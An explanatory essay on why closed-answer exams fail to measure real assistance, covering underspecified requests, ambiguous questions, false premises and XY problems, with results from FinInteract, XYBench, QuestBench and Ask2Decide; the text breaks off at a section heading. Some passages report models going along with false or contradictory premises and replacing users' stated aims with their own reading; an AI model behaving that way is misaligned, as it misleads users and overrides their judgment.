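# What Closed-Answer Exams Leave Out of Real Assistance

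## What an exam question assumes and a real request does not

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer requests typed in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word, then trained further to give useful replies. New models appear every few months, and people have to choose between them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) lists two common ways to find out which is better. Testers can show people two replies to the same message and ask which they prefer, or they can run a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers.

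Benchmarks of that kind work like school exams, and developers quote the scores when they release a model. But most people who open an assistant aren't asking exam questions. They want a training plan, a better cover letter or advice about a friend who has gone quiet, and they often leave out something the answer depends on. It is unclear how well an exam score measures a model's ability to give this kind of help. A more contentious claim is that training models to do well on exams makes them worse at giving it. Judging either issue requires knowing what the exam format contains.

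### How closed-answer questions work

A closed-answer question consists of a prompt (the text given to the model), a set of possible replies and a marker. The possible replies may range from four letters to all the whole numbers. The marker compares the model's reply with the answer key and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The model's accuracy is its average mark over all the questions. "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise the model's accuracy but can't lower it.

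MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a typical case, with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The tester usually gives the model the entire question and often lets it reply only with the letter of one option (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025, *ChatBench*). GPQA has the same format, but its questions are in graduate-level science. GSM8K consists of elementary math word problems and is graded on the final number. All three are several years old and serve here as examples of the format, not as measures of what the best models can do now.

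Closed-answer exams are cheap to run and easy to repeat. Chang and colleagues asked two models 396 MMLU questions in three ways, 50 times each, and got 118,800 answers for little more than the price of computing time. To learn how people fared with the same models on the same questions, they had to recruit hundreds of workers at a base rate of $5 each, and they collected 7,336 conversations. Anyone with the question file can also run the exam again next year on a different model and compare the scores.

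Exam marks are hard to dispute. If the correct answer is 33 and a model answers 22, it is marked wrong however thoughtful the reply was. The answer key itself may be wrong. An outside team that rechecked samples of MMLU questions found many errors in some subjects, including virology, so Chang and colleagues chose subjects in which 92% to 99% of the questions had passed. But people can find and correct an error in a key, while they may never agree on whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone.

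### Five assumptions, and a dog

These strengths depend on work that the question writer does beforehand. One stored answer can serve for every model and every reader only if five things hold:

1. Everything needed for the answer is in the prompt.
2. The prompt has one intended reading.
3. An answer exists.
4. The same answer suits everyone who might ask.
5. The first reply is the last, so nothing that happens afterwards counts.

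The following word problem meets all five. A dog weighs 12 kilograms, and its medicine is given once a day at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. How many milligrams does the dog get each day? The answer in the key is 60.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for whether models hold back from answering when they should, includes a request that a dog owner might type: "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The arithmetic is the same as in the word problem, but the dog's weight is missing. The dose would be 20 mg for a 4 kg terrier and 200 mg for a 40 kg dog, so any single number is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten. A request is underspecified when it lacks a fact or preference needed to answer it well. This one probably doesn't look incomplete to the owner, who can see the dog.

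Even if the assistant knew the dog's weight, it would not know what the owner means by "how much." The word problem states its unit and period, but the owner might want milligrams per dose, milligrams per day or a number of tablets. If a 12-kilogram dog needs 60 milligrams and each tablet contains 20, "sixty" and "three" are both correct, depending on whether the owner is asking about milligrams or tablets.

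The owner's question has no correct answer until the owner provides the weight. The writer of the word problem made sure it had an answer by working one out before storing it. People who type requests give no such guarantee. Some of their questions can't be answered however much detail they add, because nobody knows the answer. Others rest on a mistake, such as a misread label, which would make the owner's dose wrong even if the calculation were right.

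The answer to the word problem is 60 milligrams whether a schoolchild or a vet solves it. When owners ask about a real dog, an accurate reply that helps one may serve another badly, even if their dogs weigh the same. A breeder who has dosed dogs for years may want only the multiplication. Someone with a first puppy may need to know how to weigh it (by standing on the bathroom scales with the dog, then without) and that the clinic will confirm the dose over the phone.

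The last assumption is that the conversation ends after one reply. A very good reply to the owner is "How much does she weigh?" The owner can answer in a few seconds, and the rest is then easy. A numerical answer key gives this reply 0 because it contains no number, and an exam has no owner to answer it. The assistant could also give the rule, 5 milligrams per kilogram, with one worked example. That would help immediately, but it wouldn't match a key that holds a single number either. An examiner can partly fix this by adding an option such as "not enough information", which gives credit for noticing the gap. The exam would still give no credit for asking about the right thing or for what the assistant does with the answer.

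### What people bring to assistants

*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) gives an early count of how often real requests break these assumptions. The researchers drew 600 English queries at random from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had a language model sort them into three classes. A query was critically underspecified if it left out something important enough to make a high-quality answer difficult, slightly underspecified if a good answer was possible anyway, and otherwise sufficient. More than 23% were critically underspecified. One person wanted somewhere to park near 72nd Street. Another wrote that a friend barely talked to them anymore and that they didn't know why.

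The figure is rough because it depends on a model's judgment of what counts as important. Many OpenAssistant users also had experience with prompting, and Herlihy and colleagues suspect that novices leave out more. By this estimate, about a quarter of requests can't get a good answer right away, but the rest can, so an assistant that responded to every message with a question would annoy people most of the time.

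Chatterji and colleagues sampled a much larger set, about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from 2024 and 2025. They took one message from each and had language models classify it, so that no researcher read the messages. Nearly 80% of use fell into three categories: Practical Guidance, Seeking Information and Writing. The distinction between the first two roughly matches whether one answer suits everyone, as exam questions assume. Seeking Information covers requests for facts that should be the same for all users, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon by age and gender. Practical Guidance covers advice that depends on the user and can change as the conversation goes on, such as a workout plan for a runner's goals and current fitness.

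Almost half of all use fell under those two headings, so a good part of what people want resembles an exam question. Someone could put the marathon times in an answer key and mark replies against it. Writing is harder to mark this way, because about two thirds of Writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, translate, criticize or otherwise work on text the user had supplied, and there is no single correct way to improve a cover letter. Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by the kind of output people wanted. They classed 49% as Asking (looking for information or advice that bears on a decision), 40% as Doing (wanting a piece of work produced) and 11% as Expressing (sharing views or feelings without wanting anything done).

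Justin Miller and Wenjia Tang directly compared such uses with the available tests, and Miller summarizes the work in the University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?* Using a survey of more than 18,000 Danish workers and over four million prompts to Claude, they grouped the hundred most common tasks under six abilities, some under more than one. Reviewing work, such as checking a report for tone and clarity, came second, at 58.9%. As of May 2025, they had found no benchmark that tested it. Miller argues that this gap distorts what developers work on, because companies improve whatever is easy to score. That is plausible, but missing tests don't by themselves show what developers did in training.

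Evidence from 2026 gives a closer view of what people disclose when they ask. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study with the same main title as the earlier one, persuaded 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full ChatGPT histories, 202,590 conversations in all. Personal matters made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each country, and health was prominent among them. Coursework accounted for about a fifth, which is a reminder that some users really do bring exam questions. Conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves had grown to roughly a fifth by the end of the period. The growth also shows up within individuals: among 449 long-term users, that share rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three. (It can't be set against the 11% from Chatterji and colleagues, who counted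 messages, not conversations, and defined Expressing differently.)

One of the two researchers then read 400 of these expressive conversations in full. Nearly all contained a request as well as feelings, and the request was about the personal details. One user listed their symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. Another had paid a large sum to an online seller who then stopped replying, and wanted to know what to do. A user in Brazil pasted in a verse of scripture for explanation, then described a religious role they were preparing for and an illness that made it hard to fulfil, so the question was no longer really about the verse. An exam writer would have to remove such details, which would leave a general query with a general answer.

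This was one person's reading, with no second reader, and the donors were paid online pieceworkers, two thirds of them men. The mix of uses also varies between groups. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which draws on the public WildChat collection, Writing has the largest share of conversations at 33%, and Practical Guidance has only 15%. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella caution that WildChat users chose an unusual interface and tend to be technical. No single set of shares should be relied on heavily, but across the logs a great many requests depend on who is asking.

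### What developers say they want

The developers' own accounts of a good reply are closer to the dog owner's needs than to the exam. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, states that models must go "beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand what people intend. The new text rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. A new subsection covers how the model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to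 understand what a person wants.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, which compares the new version with the old, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the model should cover all readings of an ambiguous question if it can, and should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. OpenAI also limits how far the model should go in interpreting a request. A model that follows instructions only literally fails people in the cases they didn't foresee, but one that privately decides what they "really" want replaces their judgment with its own. An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) touches on the dog owner's problem. It gives incorrect medication dosages as an example of the errors OpenAI wanted to reduce, and tells the model to ask clarifying questions when an action depends on assumptions about what the user wants.

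Anthropic has a comparable document for Claude, which it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's document consists mainly of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes the text as an account of the values and behavior it hopes for, with the reasons behind them. On this approach, a reply should come from an understanding of those reasons.

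Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution's ideals. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news report, quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The companies still have to train their models to give the help these documents describe, and training also uses exam questions.

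### Where exam questions enter training

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training, teaches it to predict the next word across a huge body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so developers typically train it in three more stages. They first show it example replies to imitate. Then they train it on human preferences. People compare or grade replies, a second model learns to predict their verdicts, and the assistant learns to produce replies that the second model rates highly. The third stage, a more recent addition, is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems with known answers, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the working that led to correct answers more likely. RLVR has been important for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

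Closed-answer questions influence a model most directly through RLVR, where the marker's 1 or 0 becomes the reward. The example replies used in training can also include worked solutions to exam-style problems. A developer that chooses between two versions of a model by their benchmark scores also favors exam performance, even without any extra training. The term exam tuning covers any training, or any choice between versions, that aims at higher closed-answer scores.

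Herlihy and colleagues argue that preference training, although it has no answer key, can teach a model not to ask the owner about the dog's weight. An ideal assistant would choose its replies to maximize the expected value of the whole conversation given the user's goal θ, which the assistant can't see. Preference training as they describe it maximizes the expected value of U(θ, q, a), the worth of one reply a to one query q, as judged by a paid annotator who has to guess the user's θ. The benefit of a clarifying question comes in the following turn, which the annotator never sees, so the question looks unhelpful compared with a reply that at least attempts an answer.

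When they tested GPT-4, the leading model at the time, it usually answered directly even when the query lacked something critical. This result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they changed the model's instructions rather than retraining it under a different scheme. If they are right, preference training is a source of the habit of answering at once, independent of exams, and an experiment meant to show that exam tuning causes the habit has to rule out preference training.

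## Requests with missing facts, several readings or a mistaken aim

The dog owner's request lacks one fact, and the assistant can get it by asking. Other requests are hard to answer directly because the wording has two possible meanings, the question rests on a false belief, or the person has chosen a method that won't get them what they want. Researchers often group several of these problems under "ambiguity", but they call for different replies. For example, asking for more detail helps the dog owner but not someone whose question rests on a false belief.

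### Four faults that look alike

Of the three problems, a missing fact is the easiest to define. *QuestBench* is a set of reasoning puzzles that each lack one necessary value. It represents each puzzle as variables and the rules that connect them. Once the solver learns the missing value, the rules determine the answer, so the best reply is to ask for that value and nothing else.

In real requests, a missing fact can be hard to notice. A tenant might ask, "My lease ends on 31 March. What's the last day I can give notice?" The answer is the end date minus the notice period, which the tenant hasn't mentioned. If the lease requires one month's notice, they have until the end of February; if it requires two, they have until the end of January. This is harder than the dog's dose because one month is a tempting assumption. It may often be right, but a tenant whose lease requires two months will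 find out too late. A good reply gives both dates and tells the tenant to check the lease, or asks what the lease requires.

A request can seem complete to the user, who knows what they mean, even when its wording allows another reading. In *FinInteract*, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) give the example "What was Workday's operating income growth rate?" The answer is 126.8% under GAAP, the standard American accounting rules, but 26% for the same period on the non-GAAP basis, which adjusts those figures. Someone who doesn't work with company accounts may not know that two versions exist. A good reply gives both figures with labels, or asks which one the person wants in words they can understand. Sewon Min and colleagues described this problem early on for question answering in *AmbigQA* (2020), a collection of general-knowledge questions that can have several correct answers.

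Sometimes people make a request before they know what they want. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes an invented manager who asks a colleague to look into the Henderson account before Friday. The colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager replies that this isn't what was needed but can't say what was, and the request changes to a call to the client and then to a short summary for a meeting. The manager couldn't have worded the first request better, and being asked "Which do you mean?" wouldn't have helped much. A rough draft might have helped, since it is often easier to reject something than to describe what you want.

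A false premise is a mistaken belief on which a question rests. *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (2025), a study of misinformation in users' questions, gives the example of someone who asks how far to live from a 5G tower to avoid radiation. The question has only one reading, but no distance is correct because the tower does not give off harmful radiation, and more detail from the user would not change that. A reply that names a distance, even cautiously, strengthens the belief that the tower is harmful.

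In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Pu and colleagues write that safe medical communication typically handles questions based on a misconception by addressing the misconception, then responding to the patient's underlying situation instead of the original question. Someone who asks about 5G may be deciding whether to rent a flat opposite a mast, or may have headaches they can't explain, and an answer that stops at "that's a myth" is not much help with either.

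Earlier work found that language models often fail to challenge false premises, as Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) note in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* tested reasoning models on problems that contradict themselves. GPT-5.2, on its high reasoning setting, went along with 36% of the synthetic ones, and with 70% when the researchers excluded problems that were too hard for it anyway. But Anthropic's models began pushing back on nonsensical prompts more than 70% of the time towards the end of 2025, and later more than 90%, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. GPT and Gemini models remained less likely to do so.

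People can also ask a clear question about the wrong thing. In what programmers call the XY problem, someone wants X, assumes that Y is the way to get it, and asks only about Y. LLM-Coding's *XY Problem* traces the idea to the online help forums of the early 2000s. *XYBench* (Wiggers, 2026) gives the example of someone whose frosting keeps sliding off their cupcakes because the cupcakes are still too warm, but who asks how to thicken the frosting. Cornstarch would thicken it, but it would probably still slide off. A good reply tells the baker to let the cupcakes cool and explains why thickening the frosting won't solve the problem.

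It is hard to tell from a request's wording that its aim is mistaken. Kilian (2025) points out in *Right Answers to Wrong Questions* that search engines have learned to handle typos and vague terms, but that a query such as "Where's the closest Italian restaurant?" contains neither. It is still the wrong question for a traveller whose gate closes in ten minutes.

The XY problem overlaps with the false premise, since the baker falsely believes that thicker frosting will stay put. According to PyTorchKR's *XYBench* (2026), a Korean summary of the XYBench paper, earlier work on false premises dealt mainly with mistaken facts. XYBench, a collection of XY problems, deals with mistakes about how to break a problem down and which method to use. Checking each statement for truth won't catch these mistakes, because cornstarch really does thicken frosting.

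The distinctions matter because benchmark designers have to decide which reply to reward. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, built 211 research tasks with 463 points at which the model should stop and ask the user. At 27% of these points, the user's description contains a factual error. At the others, the description fits several things, or leaves open which version or standard the user has in mind. Asking makes sense when someone has misremembered the year of a film, because they can offer another clue, but the person worried about 5G has none to offer.

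### One question, two correct answers

FinInteract shows what happens when an exam stores one answer to an ambiguous question. Its main example is "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" In 2023 the whole company made $46.75 billion, while its Family of Apps segment, which includes Facebook and Instagram, made $62.87 billion. The segment made more than the company because Meta's other segment, Reality Labs, lost about $16 billion. Both figures are correct and come from Meta's annual filing.

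Wang and colleagues collected 173 questions of this kind about 61 companies, 53 in English and 120 in Chinese. Each comes with a short context that settles the meaning without containing the answer. For Meta, the context is that the user wants total company results for the year under US accounting rules. The researchers call the reading that fits the context "intended" and the other, defined as what a non-expert would assume from the question alone, "default".

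An ordinary exam accepts only one of these answers. If the key holds the default figure, a model that misses the ambiguity gets full marks whenever it picks that figure, while a model that detects the ambiguity, checks with the user and correctly gives the other figure gets none. The single-key problem is that the mark depends on which reading the question writer had in mind and can't distinguish a lucky guess from an understood request.

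Wang and colleagues marked the same replies twice, once against the default reading and once against the intended one. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, each of the 173 questions with a passage from the filing that contained both figures. The model had no indication of which figure the user wanted and could not ask questions. Its answers matched the default in 37.0% of cases (about 64 questions) and the intended reading in 12.1% (about 21), while the remaining half matched neither. An exam with default keys would therefore have given it about three times the score of an exam keyed to the intended readings.

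To test whether exam writers would store the default in the answer key, five annotators read the questions and passages without the context and each wrote down the answer they would treat as correct. They were unanimous on 93% of the questions, chose the default 66% of the time, and noticed a second defensible answer in fewer than 8% of cases. This is good evidence that ambiguous questions can get into exams without anyone noticing. The 66% figure also makes the factor of three look a little high. If a third of the keys held the intended reading, and GPT-4o favored the default equally throughout, its exam score would have been closer to 29% than 37%.

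The researchers also let models send yes-or-no questions to a simulated user, a second language model that knew the context. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched each reading.

| Model and conditions | Default reading | Intended reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, passage only | 37.0 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, passage and questions | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5, passage only | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5, passage and questions | 12.1 | 20.2 |

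GPT-5 improved when it could ask for clarification, and GPT-4o got worse. Among the models that took all 173 questions with the option to ask, the open-weight Qwen3.5-35B scored highest, at 28.9%, but it had scored 35.8% without asking. When the researchers told five of the models which reading the user meant, all five found the right figure in the filing for between 90% and 95% of the questions.

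GPT-4o asked at least one question on 99% of the items and nearly always asked about the right kind of ambiguity. But in 87% of its failures, it responded to the user's reply by asking for another detail, such as the exact period, instead of giving a figure. When the researchers required GPT-5 to ask four questions before answering, its score fell from 20.2% to 1.5%.

### How much of the gap is built in

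Some of these low scores result from how Wang and colleagues chose their questions. GPT-5 wrote candidate questions, and an automatic checker tried each one ten times without the context. The checker discarded a question if two or more attempts reached the intended reading and its answer. A model therefore rarely reaches the intended answer to the remaining questions unaided, so it is unsurprising that the five models scored only about 1% when they answered from memory.

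The filter probably also widens the gap between GPT-4o's two marks, because it removes questions on which models tend to choose the intended reading. The figures of 37.0% and 12.1% show that a single answer key can badly misstate how well a model serves a particular user, but not how often GPT-4o misreads financial questions in general.

The label "default" is also doubtful in some cases. Most people who ask for Meta's operating income presumably mean the whole company's, yet the default in that example is the figure for one segment. The annotators wrote down the intended answer a third of the time without seeing the context, which suggests that there are other such cases.

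The gap between being told the intended reading and having to find it out is more reliable. A model can get the information the filter withheld by asking a good question, so the filter doesn't prevent it from answering correctly. However, the simulated user could say only yes, no or "I don't know", while a real user who was asked "Do you mean the whole company or one segment?" would say which. Two people with financial training tried 50 of the questions, were allowed one yes-or-no question for each, and got 30.0% right. The best full-run model scored about the same under a looser limit.

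Other results suggest that the yes-or-no format isn't the whole explanation. GPT-5-mini tended to ask open questions, but when Wang and colleagues gave it a simulated user that would answer them, it still got none of 50 right. In tests by Tao and colleagues, the simulated user gives descriptive clues, and the best of the eleven models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, completed 43.1% of the tasks. Newer models also do better on FinInteract. In a smaller run of 50 questions, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 44.0% when it could ask the user questions and 46.0% when it couldn't, a difference of one answer.

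Wang and colleagues repeated the double marking on 200 questions from AmbigQA to see whether the effect was peculiar to finance. GPT-4o gave an answer that was correct on some accepted reading 84.0% of the time and matched one chosen reading 39.0% of the time, a ratio of 2.2. Arithmetic could account for most of this gap. If a question has two correct answers and the researchers pick one as the target, a model that knows both but can't ask which is meant will match the target about half the time. (When they picked the target at random, the ratio was still 2.1.) The ratio is therefore better evidence about marking against a single answer than about GPT-4o. The model's behavior when it was free to ask is more revealing, because it did so on only 2.5% of the questions.

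### Answering the question behind the question

XYBench tests requests that are clearly worded but based on a mistaken plan, so asking the user what they mean wouldn't help. The research institute Ai2 made the 8,115-question benchmark with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, Johns Hopkins and the chip company NVIDIA. The programming site Stack Overflow supplied 1,557 questions, each with a reply that mentioned the XY problem. Another 184 come from related sites, and the researchers gathered 102 by hand on subjects such as cooking, sewing and home repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the other 6,272. It picked steps from wikiHow instructions that beginners tend to get wrong, then wrote questions that a beginner making those mistakes might ask.

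One of the programming questions is how to parse XML with a regular expression. XML stores data between tags, often with one pair inside another. A regular expression is a pattern for matching text, and it tends to break on nested tags. The user wants the data, which an ordinary XML parser would extract reliably.

The researchers look for three elements in a reply: the solution the user asked for, an explanation of why that solution doesn't serve the user's goal, and a solution that does. For the XML question, these are the pattern, a warning about nested tags and the advice to use a parser. They record which elements a reply contains and which solution it focuses on. A reply that gives a long pattern and mentions parsers in the last line includes the better solution but doesn't focus on it.

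PyTorchKR reports that, on the Stack Overflow questions, five models included a solution to the real goal in 59% to 71% of their replies but focused on it in only 35% to 41%, compared with 55% of the top-rated human answers. When the researchers asked the models to choose between two finished answers, the models picked the one focused on the real goal 71% to 84% of the time. The researchers conclude that models can recognize the better answer but often fail to write it.

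The conclusion is reasonable, but the gap is smaller than it looks. Random guessing would pick the goal-centred answer half the time. If a model recognized the better answer on some questions and guessed on the rest, a score of 71% to 84% would mean that it recognized the better answer on 42% to 68% of all the questions. Choosing is also easier than writing a reply, because one of the two answers already states what the user really wants, while a model that writes its own reply has to work that out first.

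Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues, in *Is the Pope Catholic?*, had models respond to remarks that people don't mean literally. The models struggled to write fitting replies, but did substantially better when told the speaker's intention. A multiple-choice exam gives a similar hint whenever one of its options names the user's goal, so a good score may not show how well a model writes replies without options to choose from.

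Some of the difficulty lies in what a model does after it notices the mistake. In another test, the researchers added a line to each request asking the model to correct any misconception. On Stack Overflow questions, this raised the share of replies that identified the misconception by 10 to 22 percentage points, but the focus of the replies hardly changed. Models warned more often that the plan was bad, then often went on helping with it.

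A reply that covers both isn't necessarily bad. Some people who ask for a regular expression have a good reason, such as a very simple file or a computer on which they can't install anything. XYBench leaves out most such cases. GPT-5 compared the two kinds of answer to each forum question, and the researchers dropped the questions for which answering as asked was good enough. A model that redirected every user would therefore do well on XYBench, though it would be frustrating to use. OpenAI warns against models that decide what people "really" want, and XYBench can't detect this fault.

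The quality of the questions also varies. Human checkers found every label correct for 84.0% of a sample of Stack Overflow questions but only 68.5% of a sample of synthetic ones, so the Stack Overflow results deserve more weight. The synthetic questions make up more than three quarters of the total.

### When the obvious reading is good enough

One sensible objection is that the most common reading of a request is usually the right one, so an assistant that answers it at once helps most people without wasting anyone's time. FinInteract and XYBench can't refute this, because both deliberately include only cases where the obvious answer falls short. If every user who asked the FinInteract questions meant the default reading, 37.0% would be the fair score for GPT-4o and 12.1% would be irrelevant.

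Guessing works well when most people who ask a question mean the same thing by it and a wrong guess is easy to spot. Someone in Paris, Texas, who asks for the population of Paris and gets a figure of about two million will see the mistake and add the state. A wrong guess on the Meta question would be hard to spot. A user who wanted the company total and received $62.87 billion has a real figure for the right year from an official filing, so they have no reason to doubt it and could copy it straight into a spreadsheet.

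The right reading also depends on who is asking. A model learns from its training text which reading is common, but the people who ask a particular question may be an unusual group. For example, an investor comparing advertising businesses may well want the Family of Apps figure.

A training experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the objection for some questions and not for others. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to ask a clarifying question every time, then tested it on two kinds of new questions, 40 of each. On questions about which part of a company the user meant, its accuracy fell from 32.5% to 22.5%. The model had often been able to answer these directly, and the extra exchange made some right answers wrong. On questions about how to define a measure, such as Workday's growth rate, accuracy rose from 15% to 60%, because the model had little chance of guessing which definition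 the user wanted. The samples are small, but the results fit the view that a clarifying question is worth asking only where the model's guess is poor.

The objection doesn't apply to questions with false premises. Even if everyone who asks about 5G towers wants a distance, any distance would be a wrong answer. With an XY problem, the literal reading of the request is usually correct, but following it won't get the person what they want.

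The assistant can answer many ambiguous questions by covering each reading, without guessing or asking which one the user meant. For example, it can say in one sentence that Meta made $46.75 billion as a whole and that its apps segment alone made $62.87 billion, and the user can pick the figure they need. OpenAI's Model Spec recommends covering every reading where possible. This gets harder as the number of readings grows, and the median FinInteract question has four. When each reading calls for a long report or an afternoon of programming, covering them all is impractical, and the assistant has to guess or ask.

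## When an assistant should ask, and what

A clarifying question takes up the user's time, so an assistant should ask one only when the reply could change its answer, the user can provide that reply, and the likely improvement is worth the interruption. Asking what the dog weighs before suggesting a dose meets all three conditions. The dog's name has no bearing on the dose, so there is no reason to ask for it. How fast her liver breaks down the drug might affect the dose, but the owner can't know that. If someone wants another word for "happy", asking about the sentence might lead to a slightly better choice, but listing five words and letting them pick is quicker.

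### The price of a question

Some arithmetic shows when asking beats guessing. Suppose the likeliest reading of a request is right with probability p. A right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one costs them L, and a question costs them k in time and patience. If the assistant answers at once, the average value is p − (1 − p)L. If it asks and the reply settles the matter, the value is 1 − k. Asking is therefore better when

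k < (1 − p)(1 + L).

With p = 0.6 and L = 1, the limit is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so asking is worthwhile unless the question burdens the user nearly as much as a right answer helps. But the user may not know the answer or may misunderstand the question. If a reply settles the matter with probability s, and otherwise leaves the assistant to guess as before, the limit becomes s(1 − p)(1 + L). When s is 0.5, the limit drops from 0.8 to 0.4.

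Whether an assistant should ask depends on the request, because p and L vary so much. If 99% of people who ask for the population of Paris mean the French capital, and the penalty for a wrong guess is only 0.1 because the user will spot it, asking is worthwhile only if its own penalty is below 0.011. For the dog's dose, p is low and L is high, so asking for the weight is well worthwhile.

A single-turn exam instead gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a question. A model that answers scores p on average and a model that asks scores 0, so asking is never the better choice, however poor the model's best guess is. With p = 0.6 and L = 1 again, and a penalty of 0.1 for asking, a question is worth 0.9 in a conversation and a guess is worth 0.2. On the exam, the question is worth 0 and the guess 0.6.

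### Exams that reward a question

An exam can get around this by making a question the correct answer. Each puzzle in *QuestBench* lacks one value, and the model has to pick the question that would supply it. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, picked correctly 98% and 91% of the time on two sets of elementary math problems, but only 50% on logic puzzles and 42% on planning puzzles. The scores are old, but the gap suggests that a model can be good at spotting what is missing from a short word problem and poor at it when many rules interact. Because the model has to pick a question, the scores don't measure whether it would have asked one unprompted.

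An exam can also let the model ask questions and get replies. *MIRA-Math* (Al Bateh and Saab, 2026) contains 2,310 math problems that each lack exactly one necessary fact, which the model has to request in its own words. A second model, given only that fact, provides it if the request matches and otherwise declines. A program then checks the final answer. GPT-5.1 failed to get the missing fact in 20.0% of problems and the much weaker GPT-4o mini in 21.3%, so they were about equally good at asking. But GPT-5.1 solved 68.9% of the problems and GPT-4o mini only 24.8%, mostly because the weaker model made math mistakes after getting the fact.

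A test with an answer key can still give credit for asking a question. But both tests are simpler than real life, because one fact is always missing and it always matters.

### Facts that change the plan

Real requests often lack many facts, most of them unimportant. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested whether models can identify which missing facts to ask about. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The model receives a short request and the organization's records, which are incomplete or out of date. An operator, played by a person or a simulated user, knows several current facts that the records lack. The model can question the operator, run optimization software and submit a plan. It is told that only its first plan counts.

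In one Ask2Decide task, the model plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 can return as late as 11:40, but the operator knows it must be back by 10:00. The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. The two facts sound equally important, but only vehicle 1's return time affects the best plan. Many of the decisive facts in Ask2Decide are paired with a similar-sounding fact that doesn't affect the best plan.

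Tang and colleagues measure how much a fact matters by what they call its regret. Every plan has a loss: 0 if it is the best possible, 1 if nobody could carry it out, and something in between if it works but costs more than it should. For a fact h,

regret(h) = the minimum, over all plans, of the larger of two losses: the plan's loss if h is true and its loss if h is false.

The regret is how badly the safest plan could still turn out for a planner who doesn't know whether h holds. If one plan is best either way, the regret is 0 and there is no reason to ask. In a candy-blending task, for example, a new price for glucose syrup cuts the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the regret is 0. A new price for maltose does change the best blend and has a regret of 0.093.

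Which questions are worth asking also depends on what the planner already knows. In the ride task, vehicle 1's return time has a regret of 0.353 for a planner who has only the records, but 0.007 for one who knows all the other facts. A 25-minute limit on each ride has a regret of 0 for the first planner and 0.141 for the second. A fixed list of questions would therefore work badly.

When the researchers supplied every fact at the start, 5% to 28% of first plans were infeasible, meaning they broke at least one real requirement. When the models had to ask, 58% to 98% of first plans were infeasible. The table gives each model's results when it had to ask.

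| Model | Questions per task | First plans infeasible (%) | Decisive facts learned (%) | Look-alikes learned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58 | 52 | 41 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79 | 39 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81 | 43 | 38 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98 | 3 | 0 |

GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. The other three models learned 39% to 52% of the facts that change the plan and 32% to 41% of the similar facts that don't, so they only slightly favored the facts that mattered. Asking more questions didn't fix this. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions on average and learned 37% of the facts that change the plan and 39% of the similar ones that don't. The models could have used the tools they had to choose better questions. For example, before asking about a vehicle's return time, a model can solve the problem with an earlier return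 and see whether the plan changes.

The high failure rates are partly due to the design. Tang and colleagues chose hidden facts that make the obvious plan fail, and the operator answers only questions about a specific object. "Are there any other constraints?" gets no answer, whereas a real dispatcher would probably mention the van that has to be back early. The comparison between decisive facts and look-alikes is sounder because the same rule applies to both.

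The models could revise a rejected plan twice. The share of GLM-5.3 Flash's plans that were infeasible fell from 98% to 58%, even though it asked almost no questions, because it could learn from a rejection that something was wrong and often which part. A test that marked only the final plan would credit this trial and error, which doesn't help a dispatcher whose vans have already left.

### People and simulated users

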